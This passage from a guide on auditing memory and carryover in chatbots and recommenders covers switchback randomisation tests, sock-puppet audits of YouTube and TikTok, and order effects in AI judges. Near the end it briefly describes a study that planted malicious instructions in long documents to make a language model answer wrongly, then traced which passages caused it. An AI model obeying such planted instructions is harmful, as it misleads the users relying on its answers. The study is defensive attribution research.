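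When a company switches memory off in one of five countries, an auditor might compare how well past inputs predict outputs in each country. If they predict equally well in all five, the comparison gives no evidence against a common cause. If the dependence drops sharply only in the country without memory, memory is a plausible explanation.

The weak point is the assumption that the hidden cause contributes equally everywhere. In the day-old-news example, the coefficient on the last input is 0.5 although the input has no effect. In a country where the news is twice as variable, the coefficient would be $2/(2+1) = 0.67$. That difference could look like the effect of an intervention and lead GRACE to certify a link that doesn't exist. Switching memory off might also change how people write, since users who know the chatbot forgets will repeat their details.

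GRACE also assumes that the recorded series don't affect the hidden one, but a chatbot's answers can affect its user's mood. When Zhang and colleagues simulated such feedback, mild feedback did little harm, but at a strength of 0.3, a score for finding the few real links without false ones fell to 0.32. The auditor would have a much stronger case if the company had chosen at random which accounts lost their memory, because news, moods and diets would then differ between the two groups only by chance.

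## Randomising inputs over time

An auditor who picks each input by flipping a coin doesn't need to log factors that could otherwise affect both the inputs and the outputs, such as news, moods and diets. These factors can't influence how the coin lands, so if the outputs after heads differ from those after tails by more than chance would explain, the inputs caused the difference. The auditor needs only one running system, such as a single account on a video site, provided they can keep switching its inputs.

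Technology companies call randomising inputs over time a switchback experiment, and most of the methods come from their tests on markets and platforms. If a ride-hailing company tries a new fare on half of a city's drivers, it also changes the business of the other half, so comparing the two groups is misleading. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) explains that companies instead switch the whole city back and forth between the old fare and the new one. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) relates the design to N-of-1 trials, which follow a single unit, such as one patient, through a sequence of treatments.

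Carryover is mostly a nuisance in these experiments. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) attributes it to users who remember earlier treatments and systems that are slow to apply new ones. An auditor of an AI system's memory wants to measure carryover, so some checks that platform researchers run as a precaution become the auditor's main result.

### An output for every input path

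Suppose the auditor sends one of two inputs in each period, and let $w_t$ be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A path is the sequence $w_1, \ldots, w_T$. The potential outcome $Y_t(w_1, \ldots, w_T)$ is the score the output in period $t$ would get if the auditor sent that path. With four periods there are 16 paths and 64 potential outcomes, and the auditor observes only four of these outcomes in an experiment.

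Two assumptions reduce the number of unknowns. Non-anticipation means that an output can't depend on later inputs, which leaves 30 distinct outcomes in the four-period example. This assumption holds for any system that answers before the next input arrives, but can fail if the auditor sends several questions in one request. Carryover of order $m$ means that an output depends only on the current input and the $m$ inputs before it. If $m = 1$, only 14 outcomes remain, and $Y_4(1,0,1,1)$ must equal $Y_4(0,1,1,1)$.

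Non-anticipation is usually easy to guarantee, but the carryover order is a guess about the system. It may be very large for a chatbot with stored memory.

### The exact randomisation test

A hypothetical audit of a chatbot with memory has ten blocks. In each block, the auditor flips a coin and holds a short conversation in formal English if it lands heads, or in casual English if it lands tails. The auditor then opens a new conversation and asks how tides work. A scorer who doesn't know the results of the coin flips rates the formality of the answer from 0 to 10. The question is always the same, so the auditor's style can affect the answer only through what the system has kept from earlier conversations.

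| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | formal | casual | casual | formal | formal | casual | formal | casual | formal | casual |
| Score | 7 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The test of Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, with one small change to the statistic, goes as follows:

1. Adopt the sharp null hypothesis that no path would have changed any score. "Sharp" means that the hypothesis fills in every missing potential outcome. Under all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin flips, the scores would have been 7, 4, 5, 8 and so on.
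2. Compute a statistic from the real assignment. Here, subtract the overall average of 5.5 from each score, add up the results for the formal blocks, take away those for the casual blocks, and multiply by 2/10. The answer is 2.2, which is also the difference between the two groups' averages.
3. Flip the ten coins again on paper, leave the scores where they are, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat this for all 1,024 assignments. The p-value is the share of them with a statistic at least as far from zero as the real one.

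In this example, 22 assignments qualify, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. No p-value from ten blocks can be below 1/1,024, because the real assignment always qualifies. For this statistic, the lowest possible p-value is 2/1,024, because swapping all the heads and tails gives a result of the same size. With 30 blocks there are over a billion assignments, so the auditor draws several thousand at random instead of checking them all.

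The small change is to subtract the average score. Bojinov and colleagues use the raw scores. That is also valid, but here it would raise the p-value above 0.5, because an assignment with eight heads would get a large statistic merely from having a plus sign on most of the scores.

The auditor doesn't need a separate noise baseline for this test, because if the inputs don't change the probability of any sequence of outputs, the outputs are independent of the coin, however noisy they are. The test is also valid whatever the carryover order. A small p-value is evidence of causal dependence on past inputs, but it doesn't show how far back that dependence goes. A large p-value doesn't rule out an effect like the one in the earlier XOR example.

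### How long the effect lasts

To measure the size of an effect, Bojinov and colleagues compare a system that always receives one input with a system that always receives the other. They estimate the difference from periods in which the current input and the $p$ inputs before it were all the same, where $p$ is the experimenter's guess at the carryover order $m$. They weight each such period by one divided by the probability of that run of inputs.

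If the auditor flips the coin every period and $p = 2$, three-quarters of the periods contain a mixture and are useless. Longer blocks waste less data but provide fewer independent flips. Under Bojinov and colleagues' worst-case criterion, the best compromise is to flip every $m$ periods and make the first and last blocks twice as long. For 12 periods and $m = 2$, the auditor flips in periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. In their simulation with 120 periods, flipping every period gave a variance 26% higher than this design, while flipping every three periods gave a variance only 4% higher.

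Setting $p$ too low is worse than setting it too high. In another of their simulations, the current input and the two before it each raised the output by 1, so the true effect was 3. With $p = 1$, the estimate averaged 2. With $p = 3$, it was correct on average, but its variance was 50% higher than with the correct value, $p = 2$.

Bojinov and colleagues also propose a way to find $m$. The experimenter runs two experiments, one designed for a short carryover $p_1$ and one for a longer carryover $p_2$, on separate units or on stretches of time far enough apart not to affect each other. If $m$ is no greater than $p_1$, both estimate the same effect. The test statistic is the difference between the estimates divided by its standard error:

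$$z = \frac{|\hat\tau_{p_1} - \hat\tau_{p_2}|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{p_1} + \hat\sigma^2_{p_2}}}.$$

In a simulation with $m = 2$, the estimates for $p = 2$ and $p = 3$ were 7.25 and 8.23, with variances of 23.88 and 39.00. Comparing them gives $z = 0.12$ and a p-value of 0.90, so the data are consistent with $m \le 2$. The estimate for $p = 1$ was 1.86, with a variance of 9.47. Comparing it with the estimate for $p = 2$ should have ruled out $m \le 1$, but it did not, as the p-value was 0.35.

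That experiment had 120 periods. The p-value was still 0.16 with 1,020 periods and fell to 0.037 with 2,010. Bojinov and colleagues recommend more than 100 periods per unit of $p$, which looks optimistic because the run with 1,020 periods had several times that many and its p-value was still above 0.05. Each result comes from a single simulated run, so the number of periods needed is only approximate.

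Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, offer an exact test that needs only one experiment. They divide time into sections before the experiment starts, then look at the outputs in every second section, dropping the first $m$ periods of each. If carryover lasts no longer than $m$ periods, those outputs can't depend on the last coin flip of the section before. The test therefore redraws only those last flips and recomputes the difference.

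This test seems better for auditing memory because it directly checks whether an input still matters more than $m$ turns later. The auditor works up from the shortest $m$ and stops at the first non-significant result. With 95% confidence, carryover lasts longer than every value of $m$ that the test rejected. This is only a lower bound, since a non-significant result may just mean too little data. In simulations by Liu and Zhong, the test detected carryover best when it began just beyond $m$, and less well when it appeared only at longer delays.

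### When only changes of input matter

A chatbot might comment on a user's tone whenever it differs from the tone of the previous block. A user who always writes formally would never see the comment, and neither would one who always writes casually. Comparing these two users would show no effect of input history, even though every comment depends on it.

Liu and Zhong define the total effect as the difference in output between the two constant histories, each made up entirely of one input. This is narrower than the earlier sense, in which a total effect can come from changing a single past input. Their null hypothesis of no total effect is that each output would be the same after either constant history. If $m = 1$, this makes $Y(1,1)$ equal to $Y(0,0)$, but leaves $Y(0,1)$ and $Y(1,0)$ undetermined. The exact test above redraws every coin, which produces mixed histories, and this weaker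 hypothesis doesn't determine their outputs. In simulations where the total effect was zero but mixed histories led to different outputs, Liu and Zhong found that the exact test could reject too often.

Their conditional test avoids mixed histories. Suppose an auditor runs 40 blocks of ten turns and assumes $m = 5$:

1. Before flipping any coins, the auditor pairs the blocks into 20 sections of 20 turns.
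2. After the experiment, the auditor keeps the sections in which both blocks received the same input. Each section has a 50% chance of this, so about ten remain.
3. The auditor drops the first five turns of each remaining section, because inputs from the previous section could still affect them. In the last 15 turns, every recent history is constant.
4. To get the p-value, the auditor flips one coin for each remaining section, assigns the whole section accordingly, and leaves all other inputs as they were.

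If ten sections remain, there are again 1,024 possible assignments. The test needs at least five sections to reach a p-value below 0.05, and in this design the chance that fewer than five remain is about 0.6%. A longer carryover can leave too few usable sections. One design that Liu and Zhong consider has 300 blocks of 1,000 ride requests and an assumed carryover of 5,000 requests. Each section then needs six blocks, only one section in 32 is usable on average, and the chance of having fewer than five usable sections is 98%.

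An auditor who wants to know whether past inputs matter at all should test the sharp null, because a reaction to a change of tone is a dependence on the past. The conditional test suits a narrower question, such as whether people who always write casually get worse answers than people who always write formally. Unlike the test of the sharp null, it also relies on the assumed carryover order.

### Effects lag by lag

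Flipping the coin for every input, instead of for every block, shows how an effect changes with time. In the invented system $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.4\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, substituting the equation into itself gives

$$y_t = 0.4\,x_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_{t-2} + 0.1\,x_{t-3} + 0.05\,x_{t-4} + \ldots + \text{noise}.$$

An auditor who sets each $x$ to +1 or −1 by coin flip can estimate these numbers without knowing the equation. For the effect at lag 3, the auditor averages the outputs that came three turns after a +1, subtracts the average of those that came three turns after a −1, and halves the result. The other inputs are independent of that coin flip, so their effects average out. The auditor does not need to control for past outputs, the step that produced the false positive for accounts with longer answers.

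Detecting effects at longer lags takes far more data, because halving an effect quadruples the number of turns required. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a test of this system needs roughly 70 turns for lag 1, 300 for lag 2, 1,200 for lag 3 and 4,900 for lag 4.

These are total effects of each input on the system's later outputs. Only the most recent input affects an output directly, while earlier inputs affect it through earlier outputs. The effects exclude a user's reactions, because the coin flips don't depend on the system's replies.

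Earlier outputs also affect later ones in real language models. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. He wrote the first answer himself, as if the model had given it, and compared the model's second answer after "Yes" and after "No". The two conversations differed in a single token. For some pairs, the first answer made the model more likely to give the same answer to the second question, and for others it made the model less likely to. An input that changes one answer can therefore affect the next one even if the model makes no further use of that input.

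### AI judges and the order of cases

The closest published application to AI outputs concerns language models that judge a series of items. *AMEL*, a 2026 study of how earlier messages affect such judgments, shows why the order of items should be random. It had a model evaluate 21 items in one conversation, with the clearly positive items first and the clearly negative ones last. The probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at the start to 1.0 by the 14th item. *AMEL* attributes this rise to the model's accumulating answers, but the later items were also more negative, so the probability should have risen even if earlier answers had no effect. *AMEL* found no significant drift when positive and negative items alternated.

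In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, with a new random order for each batch. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

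Some of this gap could arise without any dependence. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after a strong proposal the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can create a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding also fitted a logistic model that accounts for each proposal's quality and each batch's strictness, and an acceptance still lowered the chance of another. The effect reached back one rating for Gemini and three for Claude. In new batches, the fitted models' 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of 36 observed frequencies.

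The experiment randomised the order of the proposals, not the ratings. The earlier rating is an output, and anything that made a judge both accept one proposal and reject the next would look like an effect of the rating. The claim about earlier ratings therefore depends on the fitted model. The design does support an exact test of whether order matters, which involves shuffling the orders again with each proposal's rating still attached and recomputing the gap. The shuffled orders would have the same 1/29 problem, so that problem couldn't produce a false positive.

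### Planning an audit of a recommender

A video site's home page is convenient to test because it appears without a prompt. Suppose an auditor wants to know how long the videos an account has watched keep affecting its home page. In each block, a scripted account watches ten cooking videos or ten travel videos, chosen by a coin flip, and then loads the home page. The score is the percentage of cooking videos among the first 20 recommendations.

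The right block length depends on how quickly the site updates its profile of the viewer. If it updates within minutes, one block per hour may be enough. If it updates overnight, all the blocks from one day take effect together, so the auditor should flip one coin per day.

It is better to start with a new account, discard the first few blocks while the profile fills up, and then leave the viewing history alone, because clearing it between blocks would erase the carryover that the auditor wants to measure. With a chatbot, the auditor should start a new conversation for each block, so that messages from earlier blocks aren't resent to the model and can't affect its answers that way.

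The number of blocks needed depends on the noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooking block raises the next score by 16 percentage points compared with a travel block, that the effect halves with each further block, and that the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. A regression on several past coin flips then has a standard error of $2 \times 10/\sqrt{n}$ points for each lag, where $n$ is the number of blocks. With 200 blocks, which take a little over eight days, the standard error is 1.4 points and the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 points. The effects at the first three lags are at least that large. Detecting the 2-point effect at the fourth lag with the same probability would take 800 blocks.

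The auditor should save the full list of coin flips and choose the statistic before the test begins. A good choice is the largest effect among the first five lags, found again in each redraw. One p-value then covers all five lags without a correction for multiple tests. The script must also follow the list whatever the site recommends, because skipping a block when the home page looks odd would make the inputs depend on the outputs again.

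### The future-input placebo

The next block's coin flip can't affect the current home page, so the auditor should include it in the analysis as a placebo. Its estimated effect should be close to zero. In the example with 200 blocks, an estimate beyond about 2.8 points in either direction would be a warning, although one sound experiment in twenty will produce such an estimate by chance. Likely causes are wrong timestamps, a home page that loaded after the next block had begun, or a script that reacted to the recommendations.

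An exact version takes more care, because inputs up to the present may well have affected the outputs, and redrawing them is valid only if they haven't. Liu and Zhong keep the coin flips fixed up to a block chosen in advance and redraw the later ones. They compare the real and redrawn sequences using only outputs from before the sequences first differ, and double the resulting probability to keep the error rate below the chosen level.

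The same check is less informative in a log audit. In the day-old-news example, tomorrow's prompts are unrelated to today's answers, so the log would pass despite the common cause. A log can also fail for the harmless reason that answers influence later prompts. Randomising the inputs avoids both problems.

### Updates, unusual histories and lasting notes

If the company replaces the model halfway through, the exact test still has the right rate of false alarms, because the update doesn't depend on the coin flips. The estimated effect is harder to interpret. If a cooking block raised the score by 16 points before the update and by nothing after it, the estimate will be about 8 points, which isn't the effect for either version. The auditor can look for this by comparing the estimates from the two halves of the test, though each will have a larger error.

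The test also measures effects only for the kind of history that the coin produces. Few people alternate between cooking and travel at random for eight days, and a recommender might react differently to someone who has watched nothing but cooking for a year. Averages over random histories can also miss an effect entirely. For the chatbot that comments on changes of tone, the average effect is zero at every lag, because a formal message is equally likely to follow a casual message or another formal one. To detect this effect, the auditor would need a statistic that compares pairs of successive inputs.

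A similar problem affects audits in which a second language model plays the user. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) study how conversations with AI systems affect people's attitudes. They point out that randomly assigning people to a rude or polite chatbot identifies the effect of the assignment but not, without further assumptions, the effect of the conversation that follows. In their example, a therapist calms a rude chatbot down, while an internet troll makes it worse. Likewise, if an auditor randomly tells a simulated user to be formal, the randomisation controls only the instruction, and the audited system's replies also influence everything the simulated user writes afterwards.

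Long carryover is the most serious limitation. Bojinov and colleagues warn that when carryover lasts almost as long as the experiment, their estimates become too variable to be useful. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) allows for carryover of one period at most, which may be reasonable for some markets but not for a chatbot that keeps notes. A remark such as "I'm vegetarian" may create a note that stays until someone deletes it. Once the remark has been sent, sending or withholding it in later blocks may change nothing. A single account then provides little more than one comparison, between the blocks before the remark and those after it, so the auditor needs many accounts.

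## Comparing accounts with different histories

An auditor who needs many accounts usually gives a group of sock puppets the same history, lets some diverge, and compares what the system shows them. The auditor should choose at random which ones diverge, as in a switchback experiment. Researchers have mostly used this method on video sites, where a script can build a history just by playing videos, but it would also suit a chatbot with stored memory.

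Comparing two accounts tests different things depending on when their behaviour differs. If they differ early and then behave identically, a difference in their recommendations means that the early history still affects them. If they share a past and differ only during the measurement, the comparison tests how the system responds to new behaviour, which even a system with a very short memory could do.

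### Building the history

The simplest method is to invent a history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) used about 100,000 scripted viewers, each of which watched 100 videos of one political leaning for 30 seconds each. Copying a real person's viewing takes more work but avoids histories that nobody would have. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used histories from a panel of 87,988 US web users. The bots also copied how long people watched and paused, but halved those times.

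A script may perform an action that the site then ignores. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, while likes and follows may have had no effect in some of its tests. Checking that the history has registered is therefore a useful first step. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) first checks whether its partisan accounts' video feeds reflect their political leaning, then compares the comments they see.

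Apart from their histories, the accounts should match. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) ran all 35 accounts for a topic at the same time, from one region and with the same birth date. Each account had its own IP address, because accounts that share one might affect each other. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan using machines physically located there. It ran 232 trials in the capital and 232 in a village where few people speak Russian, all at the same time, and found similar recommendations in both places.

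Escher and colleagues also used each sock puppet only once, so that nothing could carry over from an earlier trial. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused more than 150 Google accounts after clearing their watch histories. Their first measurements on the cleared accounts showed no sign of the old topics, but clearing a history may not remove every effect of past viewing. Any remaining effects mostly add noise if the auditor assigns reused accounts to groups at random, but they can bias the result if the same accounts always play the far-right viewers.

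### Identical twins

Two accounts with the same history won't get the same recommendations, so an auditor needs to compare accounts with identical histories to measure the noise. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one of their own scripted TikTok accounts watch cooking videos, then copied its watch history to four new accounts. They listed the next 200 recommendations for each account without watching or skipping any, since either would have changed the feed. The copies received many more cooking videos than three accounts with no history, and the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the copies from one another or from the original.

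This check has limited precision. If about 30% of the videos were about cooking, the share of cooking videos in two lists of 200 would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 1% level that Kaplan and colleagues used.

Their test also treats each video as an independent observation. In the main experiments, however, the accounts watched or skipped the videos they received, and an account that happens to receive and watch several cooking videos early will probably receive more. Twins can therefore end up with different shares of cooking videos even though they were treated identically. If the underlying share varies between twins with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the test would find a difference between them about 16% of the time instead of 1%.

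A safer test treats each account as one unit and shuffles the history labels among the accounts, as in the randomisation tests for switching inputs. With four accounts per history, there are 70 ways to divide the eight accounts into two equal groups, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. With two accounts per history, there are only six ways, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.33, however many videos each account receives.

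Some audits have no twins, meaning accounts treated identically to measure noise. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, gave six YouTube accounts different backgrounds, such as feminist, medical or conspiracy videos, and recorded which abortion videos YouTube recommended. They conclude that watch history does not substantially affect the type of video, but also report several differences between the backgrounds. Each background had only one account, so neither claim has a noise baseline. Two of the accounts had no history and could have served as twins, but they began with different searches.

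### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Hosseinmardi and colleagues wanted to know whether YouTube's recommendations make people's viewing more partisan than it would otherwise be. A viewing log isn't enough to answer this, because it records what a person watched but not what YouTube offered or what the person would have watched by following the recommendations alone. If someone watches 60 far-right videos and then 60 more, the recommendations may have led them to the second 60, or they may have wanted those videos anyway.

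The researchers started with 4,583 panel members who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos between October 2021 and December 2022, and took 24,871 stretches of 120 videos from their histories. They gave each video the partisan score of its channel, where zero is neutral and the standard deviation is 0.08. Only 1.12% of the stretches had mostly far-right news, so the researchers oversampled these. Their 125 "focal users" were 32 centrists and 93 people whose far-right viewing was light, medium or heavy.

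For each focal user, four bots watched the first 60 videos of the person's history. Then they diverged for another 60:

- The control bot continued with the videos that the person had really watched.
- The second bot always took the first recommendation in the sidebar, the list beside the video that is playing.
- The third picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar.
- The fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

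The researchers planned three repetitions for each focal user and completed 2.61 on average, which gave 1,304 trajectories. They subtracted the partisan score of each recommendation-following bot from that of the control:

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{recommendations}}.$$

All four bots had the same history of 60 YouTube videos, so any later difference between them had to come from either chance or who chose the next videos.

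The difference was small for centrists. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's. In the regressions, each additional far-right video among the person's first 60 was associated with a gap 0.002 to 0.003 wider, so twenty more were associated with a gap 0.04 to 0.06 wider, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. Separate experiments with far-left viewers, and with bots that subscribed to the person's favourite channels, gave similar results.

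The experiment also explains why, in earlier logs, a burst of two to four far-right videos predicted more partisan viewing later. If YouTube had overreacted to these bursts, the bots that followed its recommendations should have become more partisan too. Instead, the gap between them and the control widened after longer bursts. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst predicts later viewing because it signals a change in what the person wants.

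Calling this gap "preference" is slightly inaccurate, however, because the control bot reproduces a mixture of the person's taste and YouTube's earlier influence. The panel members had been using YouTube with its recommendations, which had presumably suggested some of the videos in their histories. The experiment shows that letting the recommender choose everything leads to less partisan viewing than these people's actual habits did, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

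### Forgetting time

The second experiment tests dependence on the past more directly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the viewing histories of 44 users with medium or heavy consumption of far-right videos. Some bots watched 30 videos from one of these histories and others watched 120. All of them then watched 120 videos from a centrist's history. The researchers recorded the recommendations at every step and defined the forgetting time as the time until the old preference disappeared. With repetitions, the experiment produced 233 trajectories.

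Sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within roughly 30 videos of the switch. The longer far-right history made the sidebar slightly more partisan but didn't slow the decline in partisanship. The homepage changed more slowly. After the short far-right history, its average score became neutral in about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. After the long history, the average was still declining gradually when the experiment ended.

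Sidebar recommendations also depend on the video that is playing, which became moderate at the switch, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a response to the current input. The comparison between short and long histories avoids this problem because both kinds of bot were watching moderate videos after the switch.

It is also unclear how to convert 30 videos into days. The bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that the same experiment over many months might give different results. If the site gives views less weight as they age, a person who watches one video a day might wait much more or much less than a month for the change.

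These comparisons identify the effect of a whole history but not of any one video in it. Suppose 30 far-right videos raise the share of far-right recommendations by 15 percentage points. Each video may have contributed half a point, or a single video may have contributed all 15, and the difference between the accounts would be the same. To distinguish these cases, the auditor has to change one video and keep the other 29 the same. If the measured share varies between twins with a standard deviation of 5 points, the auditor needs about 1,600 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect, whereas two per group would be nearly enough for the 15-point effect.

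### Why earlier audits found bias

Haroon and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their sock puppets received recommendations that matched their political leaning and became more extreme as the puppets followed them, especially on the right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 new accounts in six political groups, reports a third result.

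Much of the disagreement between the first two studies arises because they compare different things. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 60% of the videos a far-right viewer chooses are far-right, as are 40% of the videos recommended to that viewer and 5% of those recommended to a centrist. Someone who compares the two viewers' recommendations will find that YouTube recommends videos that match people's existing leanings, while someone who compares the far-right viewer's recommendations with that viewer's own choices will find that YouTube has a moderating effect. Both findings are correct, but the first comparison is the relevant one for testing whether outputs depend on past inputs.

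Hosseinmardi and colleagues object that earlier audits had no counterpart that ignored the recommendations, so they couldn't show whether the algorithm made viewing more biased. They also object to watch histories with far more extreme content than any real user watches. The sock puppets in the Haroon study watched only videos of one leaning and weren't logged in. In tests by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, recommendations related differently to the watch history when the user was logged out.

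Haroon and colleagues found that recommendations became more extreme along the trail, whereas in the counterfactual-bot experiment the gap from the control hardly changed over 60 videos. The two studies used different histories, login states and ways of scoring politics, any of which could explain this conflict.

### Removing unwanted videos

Liu and colleagues studied what users can do about a watch history they regret. In August 2022, each of their YouTube accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the political left or the political right. Each account then repeated one of seven actions 40 times. One of the actions was a control that only refreshed the homepage. Five accounts tried each action on each topic, and 139 of the 140 accounts finished.

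Watching the videos raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. The actions then changed that share as follows, on average over the four topics:

| Action | Change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% |
| Delete a watched video from the history | −77% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
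| Dislike a watched video | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | −38% |
| Dislike a recommended video | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

The increase in the control group wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the unwanted videos would not have faded on their own. Each figure for a single topic comes from only about 50 recommendations, so the ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were the only actions with a significant effect on all four topics. In an accompanying survey of US adults, about 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

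Deleting videos from the accounts' histories removed every alt-right and left-wing recommendation from the homepages, but the share of atheist videos fell only from 32% to 24%. It was 11% before any account had watched atheist videos. The number of videos deleted from those accounts' histories matched the number watched. With five accounts, the remaining difference could be chance, but it is a reason for caution about reusing accounts after clearing their histories.

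None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues loaded the same video each time, so the current input stayed constant. Even watching 40 videos on a topic had significantly changed these recommendations for only two of the four topics. This makes it more likely that the rapid sidebar "forgetting" in the counterfactual-bot experiment was partly a response to the video playing.

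### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

These YouTube results describe the site in 2022 and early 2023, and such findings can go out of date quickly. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated earlier audits after three years, the results had changed significantly.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a test on TikTok similar to the YouTube test of unwanted videos. They copied a cooking account's history to six new accounts, each of which then received 200 more videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the two accounts that kept watching them, 16% for the two that skipped them, and 4.75% for the two that marked them "Not interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from that of accounts with no history. Further experiments covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. In 10 of the 15 runs, marking videos "Not interested" led to significantly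 fewer videos on the topic than skipping them did.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again, while others continued to reject it. They counted a "relapse" whenever the first kind received significantly more videos on the topic:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
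| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Each run compares one account with one other, so drift between twins could have produced some of these relapses. Drift is unlikely to explain the result for cooking after skipping, where all five differences went the same way. But a relapse doesn't show that TikTok retained the original interest, because the accounts were watching the topic again, and an account new to the topic would also get more of it after starting to watch it. To test whether TikTok retained the interest, the researchers would have needed accounts that started watching cooking videos at the same point but had never watched them before.

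Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed accounts for longer. In September 2025, they gave eight accounts per topic a history of 25 videos, waited a day, then had the accounts use TikTok for about an hour a day for 15 days. The accounts for US politics received 5,117 videos on their topic, compared with 735 for flat-earth theories, 126 for vaccination and 6 for climate change. The accounts also watched and liked any cooking videos that appeared, and cooking came to dominate the feeds for every topic except politics.

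The effect of a viewing history on TikTok may therefore last much longer for some subjects than for others. But these counts also reflect what the accounts watched after the first 25 videos and the supply of videos on each topic. Comparing each account with a twin that skipped the first 25 videos and then followed the same rules would have isolated the effect of the initial history.

The largest of these TikTok audits covered the 2024 US election. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks and gave each one a network address and GPS position in New York, Texas or Georgia. The partisan accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, then watched their feeds for six days. The amount of political content in those feeds jumped after the first day and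 then declined, but it stayed well above the level for neutral accounts. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

Running 21 accounts a week should have produced 567 runs, but 323 succeeded. Losing that many runs can bias a comparison if one kind of account fails more often, or fails in different weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, views and other visible engagement could not explain the asymmetry, and they say they can't determine the mechanism from their data. The Democratic and Republican histories came from different creators and may have differed in tone and subject as well as in party, so the audit shows that the difference in feeds came from the two sets of videos, but not that it came from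 their politics alone.

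## Replaying an input history with parts removed or replaced

Comparing groups of accounts can identify the effect of a whole history, but finding the effect of one message in it can take thousands of accounts. If a chatbot receives the entire conversation with each request, a tester can instead replay a recorded conversation with one earlier turn edited, which takes a single request.

The auditor should compare the answer to the edited conversation with fresh reruns of the unedited one, not with the recorded answer. People tend to investigate surprising answers, which may be rare random draws. If the system gives such an answer in only 5% of runs, it probably won't appear in the replay, whatever the auditor removed.

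### Removing one turn at a time

Suppose a user planning a dinner writes "I'm allergic to nuts" in turn 2 and "remember, I can't eat nuts" in turn 9, then asks for a dessert. For simplicity, assume the chatbot always avoids nuts if the conversation contains at least one of these turns, and otherwise always suggests a dessert with nuts.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, gives turn $i$ the score

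$$v(\text{all turns}) - v(\text{all turns except } i),$$

where $v$ is the probability of a nut-free dessert. Both turns score $1 - 1 = 0$. The auditor would conclude that neither mattered, although the allergy determined the dessert.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, found that this happens in practice. They hid a malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, so that the model Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer, and then tried to find the passages responsible. On one set of questions, leave-one-out found 13% of them. Testing each passage without the rest of the document found 77%.

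Testing each turn on its own fails when the answer depends on a combination of turns. Suppose one turn says that Dana is coming to dinner on Friday and another says that Dana is allergic to nuts. The chatbot needs both to choose a safe dessert for Friday, so neither turn has an effect on its own.

### Shapley values

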